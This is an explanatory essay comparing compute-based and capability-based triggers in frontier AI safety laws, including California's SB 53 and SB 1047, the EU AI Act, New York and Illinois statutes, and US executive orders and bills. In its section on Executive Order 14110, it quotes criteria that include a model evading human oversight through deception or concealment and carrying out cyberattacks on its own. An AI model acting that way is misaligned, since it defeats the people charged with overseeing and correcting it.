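# Should AI safety rules attach to deployed systems and demonstrated capabilities instead of training compute?

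## What can an AI safety rule attach to, and why is training compute disputed?

Frontier AI laws are meant to keep the most capable AI models from contributing to severe harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack carried out without human supervision. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted one since 2024. Legislators in all four places used training compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training a model, to separate the few models that worried them from the many thousands that did not. A developer whose model exceeds a law's compute threshold must meet the duties in that law. Critics think training compute has become a poor guide to danger. They would instead attach the rules to what a model can demonstrably do, how a finished product behaves in use, or how much damage could follow. Defenders reply that these are much harder to measure and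 that the measurements come late.

### Models, systems and the parties around them

A model is a trained network, a very large collection of numbers (the weights) that a computer adjusts during training until the network performs well. Few people use a model directly. Most use a system, which combines one or more models with the tools, instructions, software and safeguards through which people reach them. Scaffolding is the software in a system that lets a model plan, use tools, keep notes or work with other models. In a coding assistant, for example, the model writes a program, and the scaffolding runs it and returns any error messages so the model can try again.

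There is no agreed boundary between a model and a system, as Heim and Koessler (2024) observed in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a detailed defence of the compute approach from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They asked regulators to supply one. For their own purposes, they counted the weights and source code as the model, and everything beyond, such as the interface that customers' programs call, as the system. Legislation does not always clarify the distinction. California's SB 53, for example, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "engineered or machine-based system", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws.

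Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It differs from the speed of a chip, which is measured in operations per second. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations, the figure in the American state laws, would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 such chips running at full speed for roughly a year. Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it runs after training. A company can increase it by letting the model work longer on each question, without changing the training total.

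The relevant parties are the developer, who trains the model, the integrator, who builds it into a system, and the deployer, who puts the system to use. If a hospital buys a record-keeping product from a software firm that rents its model from an AI company, the hospital is the deployer. One company can hold all three roles. The statutes use "deploy" differently. Under SB 53, it means making a frontier model available to a third party, which is usually done by a developer.

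### The four choices behind every rule

Anyone drafting a safety rule has four independent decisions to make. The first is the trigger, the test that decides whether the rule applies. The second is what the regulated party has to test, which could be the bare model or the whole system. The third is who carries the duty. The fourth is when the duty falls due, which could be before training, at release, after each substantial change or once something has gone wrong.

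SB 53 combines several of these options. Its trigger is training compute, but its testing duty concerns capability. A large developer must publish a framework describing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk (roughly, mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage), and how it applies safeguards based on the results. The law's duties fall only on developers. They must publish a report at or before the release of a new or substantially modified model, submit a summary of risks from internal use every three months by default, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

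The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company that gives an existing model better tools without retraining it therefore looks first to its own published criteria to decide whether it needs a new report.

People who argue about "compute or capability" often treat these choices as one. SB 53 already requires developers to assess capability, but the results don't determine who is covered. Someone could accept 10^26 operations as a sensible trigger and still want the tests to cover complete systems, or integrators to share the work. Most arguments for compute are about the trigger alone, while many of the objections are about the other three choices.

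### How current laws decide coverage

The 10^26 threshold entered American policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to notify the government about models above it. The order is no longer in force, but the state laws use the same threshold.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model that learns from broad data) with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer. Covered developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year must publish a safety framework, summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and report on internal use. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have fewer duties.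 They must publish a short report with each release, report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk.

Late amendments narrowed the bill by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and instead required a yearly report to the legislature with recommendations. In the enacted text's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

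New York adopted the same test after amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that in the first version, a frontier model had to exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. A model could also qualify if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model, which means training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The amendments removed both the cost test and the distillation route, and replaced a test of how much a developer spent on compute with California's revenue test. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* limits the law to models that developers build, deploy or operate at least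 partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

New York's rules for frontier developers do not cover companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other firms' models, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Firms that fine-tune a large open model are harder to classify, and SB 53 is unclear about them, according to a commentary in Lawfare.

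Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The coverage test is again 10^26 operations, with a heavier tier above $500 million. Unlike the first two laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since a company that releases a frontier model will in practice release it in all three states.

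The EU AI Act sets its line ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler reported that training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate a factor of ten takes about twenty months. Under the text as of 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model falls into the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training compute exceeds 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A provider above the line can try to show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The EU therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, while the first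 test in the American states depends on compute alone. Under that test, a developer above the line cannot rebut the result, and one below it cannot be brought in.

| Law | Compute line | Size tier | Other ways in or out | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | more than 10^26 operations | heavier duties above $500 million revenue | none | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | more than 10^26 | same | exemption for academic research | 1 January 2027 |
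| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | more than 10^26 | same | none | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk class | more than 10^25, as a presumption | none in Article 51 | Commission designation; rebuttal by the provider | Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

The European classification has greater consequences than the Californian one. A provider in the systemic-risk class must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. A small team checks this work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the Commission's evaluation unit at 36 staff when its enforcement powers began.

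### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler set out the argument for attaching rules to training compute in 2024. It is best read in the context of that year, when training consisted mostly of pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of.

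Their argument begins with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error. More compute lowers error, lower error tends to come with greater capability, and a more capable model can do more harm when someone misuses it or when it fails people who rely on it. Compute is a weaker predictor at each step. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this, calling compute a crude proxy for capabilities and a cruder one for large-scale harm.

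The case for using compute is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins and calculate it before release, so both the company and the regulator know early whether a rule applies. The calculation is inexpensive, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing proprietary information. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold can exclude small firms and most universities without a special exemption. Precision matters less because the leading totals grow so fast. At fourfold growth a year, a 10% disagreement over the count equals less than a month of growth.

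Heim and Koessler also argued that training compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker and therefore less risky model. This holds for a given architecture and training method, but may not hold for a developer who finds a better method. They treated that possibility as gradual progress in the field, which regulators could address by updating the threshold.

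Later defenders have been more guarded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, described thresholds of any kind as often imperfect but necessary. It advised lawmakers to prepare to replace the metric itself as well as the number. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised SB 53's limited scope, provided the state keeps its definition of "frontier" current.

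California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The department must consider how early a company can know that it is covered, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria cover much of the practical case for using compute, which does well on all three. A capability test would start at a disadvantage on each. The department must also consider whether the definition still reaches models at the frontier, and critics of compute thresholds object mostly on this point.

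### What the count misses

An early objection was economic. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter essay from the period when the Biden order was still in force, compared compute lines with American banking rules that apply according to a bank's capital. Banks generally want to grow, so they drift into the stricter tier. Compute is a cost, and AI companies want to cut it even when no regulator is watching. A threshold then gives them one more reason. The essay cited a model from the company Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year after its release with about one eighteenth of the parameters. (Parameters are not the same thing as training compute, so the example supports the point only loosely.)

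The essay predicted that regulators would face two bad options. They could keep raising the threshold to follow the frontier, in which case the law would cover only the largest firms while smaller ones soon reached the same capabilities unregulated. Or they could leave the threshold alone, and it would come to cover much of the industry. The EU has so far left it alone. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. The figure was still unchanged in the July text, although the Commission can change it by delegated act, without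 a new law. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the figure as an initial one that needs to be adjusted over time and supplemented with capability benchmarks.

Changes in how companies train models raise a different problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, described it in a 2025 article with policy writers from Google DeepMind, which itself develops frontier models. When legislators drafted the EU Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers have since found several ways to raise capability that barely increase the total.

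Reasoning training is the clearest of these. This later stage, largely reinforcement learning, teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believed to be the same base model after reasoning training. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the score on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI guessed that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as the original pre-training. At that rate, a model pre-trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would finish below 5.5 × 10^25, well under the state threshold.

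The comparison is limited because OpenAI had not published the compute figures or confirmed the base model. Reasoning training also does not account for the whole gain, since o1-high uses more inference compute on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner case. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

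These results undercut one part of the 2024 defence, Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pre-training compute. They recommended this partly because later stages were small and partly because the scaling laws described pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four to five times a year, and that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. The state laws avoid part of this problem because they count reinforcement learning, so a developer who uses enough compute for it will eventually cross 10^26 operations. But they count an operation in reasoning training the same as one in pre-training, even though it adds considerably more capability, according to Epoch AI's evidence.

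With distillation, much of the relevant computation happens outside the student model's own training run. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count the student's run and leave out the teacher's. This omission matters less when one company trains both, because the teacher has probably already made the company a frontier developer. Its release duties apply to frontier models, however, and the student may not be one. A company that distills another company's model could stay below the compute threshold. The first version of New York's law had a distillation clause that addressed this gap, but no state law now has an equivalent.

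Compute counts can also miss other work related to training. Developers use models to write training text for other models, and generating this text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. The EU Act includes synthetic data in its total, while the Biden order did not. Developers also train separate reward models to score answers during reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI found that regulators left this work out entirely. The dispute over what to count is about legal certainty as much as risk.

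Inference compute and tools pose a harder problem, because better methods of counting training compute would not capture their effects. Epoch AI showed that OpenAI's o3 performed much better with tools than without them, with no change in training. It also gave the example of Claude Code, in which Anthropic made a general model much better at programming by connecting it to external tools and databases. These gains may not affect whether a compute threshold covers the largest developers, since their base models probably exceed it already. But they can make safety testing outdated, because a company can assess a model at release, attach far better scaffolding six months later, and have a more dangerous system on the market than the one it assessed.

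### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler had anticipated much of this. They proposed compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then establish what each model can do, and those results, not compute, would determine which safeguards a company needs. They accepted that capability evaluations and risk estimates track danger better than compute does, but argued that a first filter has to be cheap and available early, and capability evaluations were neither. Despite its criticisms, Epoch AI ended up fairly close to this view. It noted that companies decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, that auditors can check the amount afterwards, and that frontier capabilities will probably keep coming from the biggest spenders.

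The reply answers the complaint that compute predicts capability poorly, since a filter need not predict it well, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missed models. If the filter catches a harmless model, a later evaluation can correct the mistake, and the only harm in the meantime is some paperwork. But if it misses a dangerous one, nobody has a duty to run the evaluation that would reveal the error. Heim and Koessler allowed for this in principle. They said other metrics should supplement compute as it becomes a worse proxy, and suggested capability evaluations to catch the most capable models and user numbers to catch the most widely used.

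On paper, the EU Act can correct both kinds of error, through rebuttal for models above the compute threshold and designation for models below it. The state laws have neither mechanism. Covering too many models burdens developers relatively little under those laws, because most of the duties concern disclosure and small firms owe only a few of them. Covering too few is the greater worry, since California only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below 10^26 operations.

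The case for using training compute as a first filter seems strong for the few companies that train the largest models, but much weaker for a second tier that distils, fine-tunes or builds elaborate systems around mid-sized models. How much this matters depends on whether compute will keep tracking the frontier, which Epoch AI left open. It expected the biggest spenders to stay at the frontier, but warned that compute could become a worse guide even to which models are there. If the expectation holds, legislators can keep the compute trigger and concentrate on what developers must test and when. If the warning proves right, they need a different or additional trigger.

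The main alternatives are these:

- A capability-based trigger would bring a model or system under the law once it can perform specified dangerous tasks at a specified level, whatever its training cost.
- System-level duties would require tests and safeguards for the product as people build and use it, with evaluation before release and again after significant changes.
- A harm-based trigger would turn on the severity of the damage that has occurred or could occur, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money.
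- An entity-based trigger would look at the company, for instance its revenue or research spending, as the states' $500 million tier already does in part.

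## How can a law be written so that a demonstrated capability triggers it?

A capability-based trigger needs a description of what the model can do, a level at which that ability starts to matter, and someone to judge whether a model has reached it, while a compute trigger needs only a number. American and European drafters have tried five ways of writing a capability-based trigger since 2023. In nearly every case they also kept a compute figure, which usually determined who was covered.

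### A list of dangerous tasks

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model", its term for the most advanced models. One was the compute line of 10^26 operations. The other was a list of dangerous tasks, which *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, reproduces in full. It applied to models with at least tens of billions of parameters that learn from broad data, generally without human labels, and have uses in many settings. Such a model qualified if it performed at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety. The order gave three examples:

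- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or concealment.

A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform at that level, so a developer could not avoid the rule by citing a weak first result. It qualified even if the developer released it with safeguards that block the dangerous uses. The definition therefore applied to the underlying model, regardless of the protections in the finished system.

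The levels were much vaguer. The order referred to "substantially" lowering the barrier to making a weapon, but didn't specify whether the comparison was with a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. It also named no test or pass mark. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* contrasts this with counting operations, where two honest people should reach the same answer.

The list did not determine who had to report. The order required the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions for reporting, and the compute threshold applied until it did. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations. This was a crude way to aim a compute threshold at one dangerous capability, using the type of training data as a clue to what the model might do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials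 can also set the missing levels and keep them secret, as the federal government later did under Executive Order 14409.

A pure capability trigger can govern a model's release but not the decision to train it, because nobody can measure what a model does until it exists. Executive Order 14110 tried to avoid this problem by requiring reports from companies that were developing a covered model or showed an intent to develop one. But nobody had written the test for those capabilities, so a company would have had to predict its model's result without one.

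### Equivalence to a reference model

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, compared a model's performance with another model's instead of describing dangerous abilities. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute to be reasonably expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that many operations. Performance meant results on the benchmarks, or standard test questions and tasks, that developers commonly use to measure general performance.

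The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analysis describes an earlier version that had no year and covered models with "similar performance capabilities" on common benchmarks. Adding 2024 fixed the comparison to that year, so that the required performance would not rise as the leading models improved.

One advantage of this test is that general benchmarks cost less to run than tests for weapons-related skills, and many developers publish their scores anyway. It would also have covered efficient models that reach frontier performance with less compute, the gap that most worries critics of compute thresholds. Because the test depended on what one could reasonably expect, a developer could in principle have applied it before training. The trigger was therefore strictly a predicted capability, though a finished model's scores would have been good evidence of what the developer should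 have expected.

The comparison would have been hard to make. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. If so, there may have been no model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 to compare with, and a developer would have had to estimate the scores of a model that nobody had built. Models trained on the same amount of compute also vary in quality, and the bill did not specify whether the reference model should be a good one or an average one.

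General performance is also an imperfect proxy for danger. A model could match the reference on mathematics and reading comprehension while knowing little about pathogens. The test was in effect a better compute threshold, because it corrected for improvements in training methods. It left the question of danger to the duties that applied once a model met the test.

### How SB 1047 lost its equivalence test

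In June 2024 Wiener replaced the equivalence test with a cost floor. A model was now covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* explains that critics had feared the old wording would cover smaller models as they came to match the general capability of the 2024 reference.

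In its analysis *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the new floor in response to claims that the bill would burden startups. The committee stressed that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million in computing power, and that only the legislature could change that figure.

Replacing an "or" with an "and" meant that the bill's threshold would rise over time instead of falling. The law firm Foley (2024) estimated that July that a training run of 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the compute and cost conditions initially set nearly the same threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year and that the price of compute does too. After three years, a developer could match the 2024 reference performance with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the May text would cover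 the resulting model. The version with the cost floor would cover only models trained with at least 8 × 10^26 operations, 64 times as many, because that is how much compute $100 million would then buy.

The $100 million cost floor may have raised the effective compute threshold from the start. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the newsletter writer thezvi cited a rough calculation by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips. At $70 million, the floor would have raised the threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* puts the cost at over $100 million and concludes that the floor changed nothing in the short term. Under either estimate, the floor would matter more as compute got cheaper.

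The May text would mostly have erred by covering harmless models. By 2027 or so, a model at the 2024 level might be an ordinary product from a small company. Whether covering it would be a mistake depends on how one thinks about risk. If 2024-level performance was enough to help someone build a weapon, it still is, however many companies can reach it. But if dozens of similar models are already available, one more adds very little danger, so the paperwork does little good.

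The final text would have had the opposite problem, because it would have missed capable models that were trained cheaply. thezvi disliked the change for this reason but did not expect it to matter much in practice, since the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million. A developer spending just under that floor in 2026 would be behind someone else's larger, covered model. This seems right as long as the most dangerous models are also the most expensive. But a cheap model that reaches a dangerous level after the expensive ones could still do harm, because it might lack the safeguards they would have.

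Later amendments softened the bill somewhat. They extended it to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. They also allowed a state agency to reset the compute figures from 2027, but not the minimum costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### Official designation on several criteria

The EU AI Act also compares a model with other models, but it leaves more of the judgement to officials. A model falls in the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3 defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, whereas SB 1047's reference point was fixed at 2024. Indicators and benchmarks are among the tools for assessing high-impact capabilities.

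The most important route into the class for a model below the compute threshold is designation by the European Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission weighs seven criteria from Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether the model is equivalent to those already in the class. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* lists several of these criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations, and the number of registered users.

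The number of registered users does not measure capability. The annex includes it because the Commission may designate a model for its impact, and some harms grow with the number of users. A mediocre model with a very large number of users could therefore qualify. The annex sets no benchmark score above which a model qualifies, and it gives no formula for combining the criteria.

This form is the hardest to evade because it has no fixed threshold that a developer could design a model to stay just under. It is also the hardest for developers to apply to themselves. A company below the compute presumption can read the criteria, run every benchmark and still not know what the Commission will decide. The Commission also has to notice a model before it can make a decision, and its evaluation unit is small.

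### A cheap screen followed by testing

A law can also adopt the two-stage design that Heim and Koessler recommended. Compute or a benchmark score serves as an easy first screen, and whether the heavier duties apply depends on test results. The EU's rebuttable presumption has a similar structure.

The early versions of SB 1047 contained the most carefully drafted American attempt, which the bill called a limited duty exemption. A developer whose model met the coverage definition could escape most duties by giving reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. thezvi sets out the wording as it stood in early June 2024. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of several harms:

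- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- damage on the same scale from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human;
- other threats of comparable severity.

These clauses filled several gaps in the executive order's list. The harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, and developers compared the risk with what people could already do using models that had passed the test. They also had to leave a safety margin and consider what capabilities later modifications might bring out. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to demonstrate it.

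A developer could qualify for the exemption by showing that its model was no more capable in general than certain models already free of the bill's main requirements, so a company well behind the frontier would not have needed to run weapons tests. This answered much of the complaint about small models, because the bill would have exempted most of those that the equivalence test covered.

According to thezvi, opponents persistently misrepresented the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed it later in June. Within a few weeks, SB 1047 had lost both its capability-based test for coverage and its capability-based exemption. The bill still required developers to assess, before using or releasing a covered model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing critical harm. The drafters had thus moved capability from the trigger to the developer's duties, and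 SB 53 took the same approach.

Whether a two-stage rule works depends on how high the screen is set. A high screen means few companies have to test, but an efficient model may never reach the second stage. Lowering it makes many more companies pay for evaluations that are expensive and sometimes inconclusive. A low screen with an inexpensive way to get an exemption, as in the early version of SB 1047, looks like the best compromise among these drafts, provided the exemption is simple enough that small developers trust it.

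### Thresholds that companies write themselves

SB 53 describes the catastrophe to avoid and leaves large developers to write the capability thresholds in their published frameworks. These thresholds fit the company's own models and tests, can be more precise than anything a legislature would write, and can be revised by the company in weeks. But two developers with identical models may set different thresholds, and one of them may reach a dangerous level of capability without crossing its own threshold. And because coverage still depends on compute, these thresholds cannot extend the law to a company it doesn't already cover.

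The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would tighten this arrangement by requiring a large developer to identify its thresholds, assess each frontier model against them, and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The developer would also have to comply with its published framework and justify any significant change within 30 days. It could still choose a lenient threshold, but it would have to do so publicly, in a framework that meets minimum requirements set by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A breach could cost up to $1 million per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

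### What the two federal bills use

Both federal proposals copy the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations instead of using capability to decide coverage. The FRONTIER Act also defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" in nearly the same terms as SB 53.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counts operations the same way but adds a revenue condition. A company is a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It becomes a large frontier developer if that revenue was more than $500 million.

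The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers depend on both revenue and spending. Over the past 36 months, a large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A startup might spend $2 billion on AI over three years and earn $60 million in that time, $40 million of it in the last year. If it trains a model above the threshold, it is a large frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act but falls entirely outside the Great American Act. A laboratory that spends just as much but sells nothing would avoid the higher tiers under both acts.

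The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, which looks odd next to the case for capability triggers. The bill tells the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and that is a reason to lower the threshold. The Under Secretary could correct a threshold that covers too many models but not one that covers too few.

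Neither proposal is law. The Great American Act is a discussion draft that its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released for comment on 4 June 2026 (Rep. Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, and it was referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

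Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a September committee markup and for new language on containing models. House AI bills were generally moving slowly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the floor by mid-September.

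*October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal on 2 November. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats hold both chambers, according to the election results in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

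### One model under each definition

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model from scratch using 6 × 10^25 operations, counting every stage of training. On common benchmarks, it matches a 2024 model trained with 10^26. Matching that model with 60% of the compute takes only a modest improvement in methods. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, an illustrative rate, developers would make that improvement in about nine months. Nobody has yet tested the new model for dangerous capabilities.

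| Definition | Is the model covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, task list | cannot be known yet | general benchmarks do not show how well it performs the listed tasks |
| Executive Order 14110, compute line | no | below 10^26; yes if the data were mainly biological sequences |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | yes, if the match was reasonable to expect | equivalent to the 2024 reference |
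| SB 1047, final text | no | below 10^26 |
| EU AI Act | presumed yes | above 10^25, but the provider may rebut |
| Two stages, screen at 10^26 | no | never reaches the test |
| Two stages, screen at 10^25 | depends on the test | passes the screen |
| SB 53 | no | company thresholds apply only to models above 10^26 |
| FRONTIER Act | no | below 10^26 |
| Great American Act draft | no | below 10^26, whatever the company's revenue |

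The "yes" under the May text of SB 1047 is uncertain because it assumes that someone has a 2024 reference model to test against, and that the developer could have foreseen the result from the amount of compute. A developer whose new method worked unexpectedly well might argue that nobody could reasonably have predicted that its model would match the reference model.

The final text would probably still not have covered this model even if the state agency had lowered the compute line in 2027. At the 2024 price of about $100 million for 10^26 operations, the model costs $60 million to train, which is below the cost floor, and the agency had no power to change that floor. But if the company had used the same 6 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune an existing covered model, it would have exceeded both fine-tuning limits and the bill would have applied.

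In Europe the provider has a reasonable argument for exemption. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones on record, and by late 2026 a model at the 2024 level is well behind them. The Commission might accept this argument, or it might reject it because of the number of users or a particular dangerous skill, and the provider cannot be sure which until the Commission replies.

The outcome is least certain under the executive order's task list, but the list covers what matters most, the model's capabilities. Suppose tests show that the model can find and exploit software flaws across a wide range of targets. The task list would now cover it, and so would a two-stage rule with the lower screen. Its status under the American compute definitions would not change. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a dangerous model would not apply, because that power extends only to frontier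 models and this model, at 6 × 10^25 operations, is not one.

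## What happened when the US government used a capability trigger with secret criteria?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order identifies dangerous models by their hacking ability. Its text contains no compute figure, revenue test or description of the level of ability that qualifies, which security officials were to set in secret. This is the closest American policy has come to testing a pure capability-based trigger, but it was a poor test because both restrictions that companies faced that summer came before the framework was ready, and the government imposed the harsher one under a different law.

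### The mechanism in the order

Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) assigned two jobs, due within 60 days, to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence.

Their first job was to build a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they can choose to withhold them.

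The second job was to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do the following:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

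The 30 days therefore run before a limited release, and the order doesn't limit the time between that release and a public one. It also doesn't say what happens if officials haven't finished, or still object, when the 30 days end. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it over fears for innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

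Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. So the order's trigger imposes no duty on the developer of a covered model. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Section 5 also includes a clause, common in executive orders, that rules out any right a company could enforce against the government, so a developer that disagrees with a designation can't use the order to challenge it in court.

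Companies cannot opt out of designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, as saying that the NSA applies the label through a test that a company can neither see nor contest, and that the company chooses only whether to provide access. In practice, the NSA would presumably need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it could test a model already on sale without asking.

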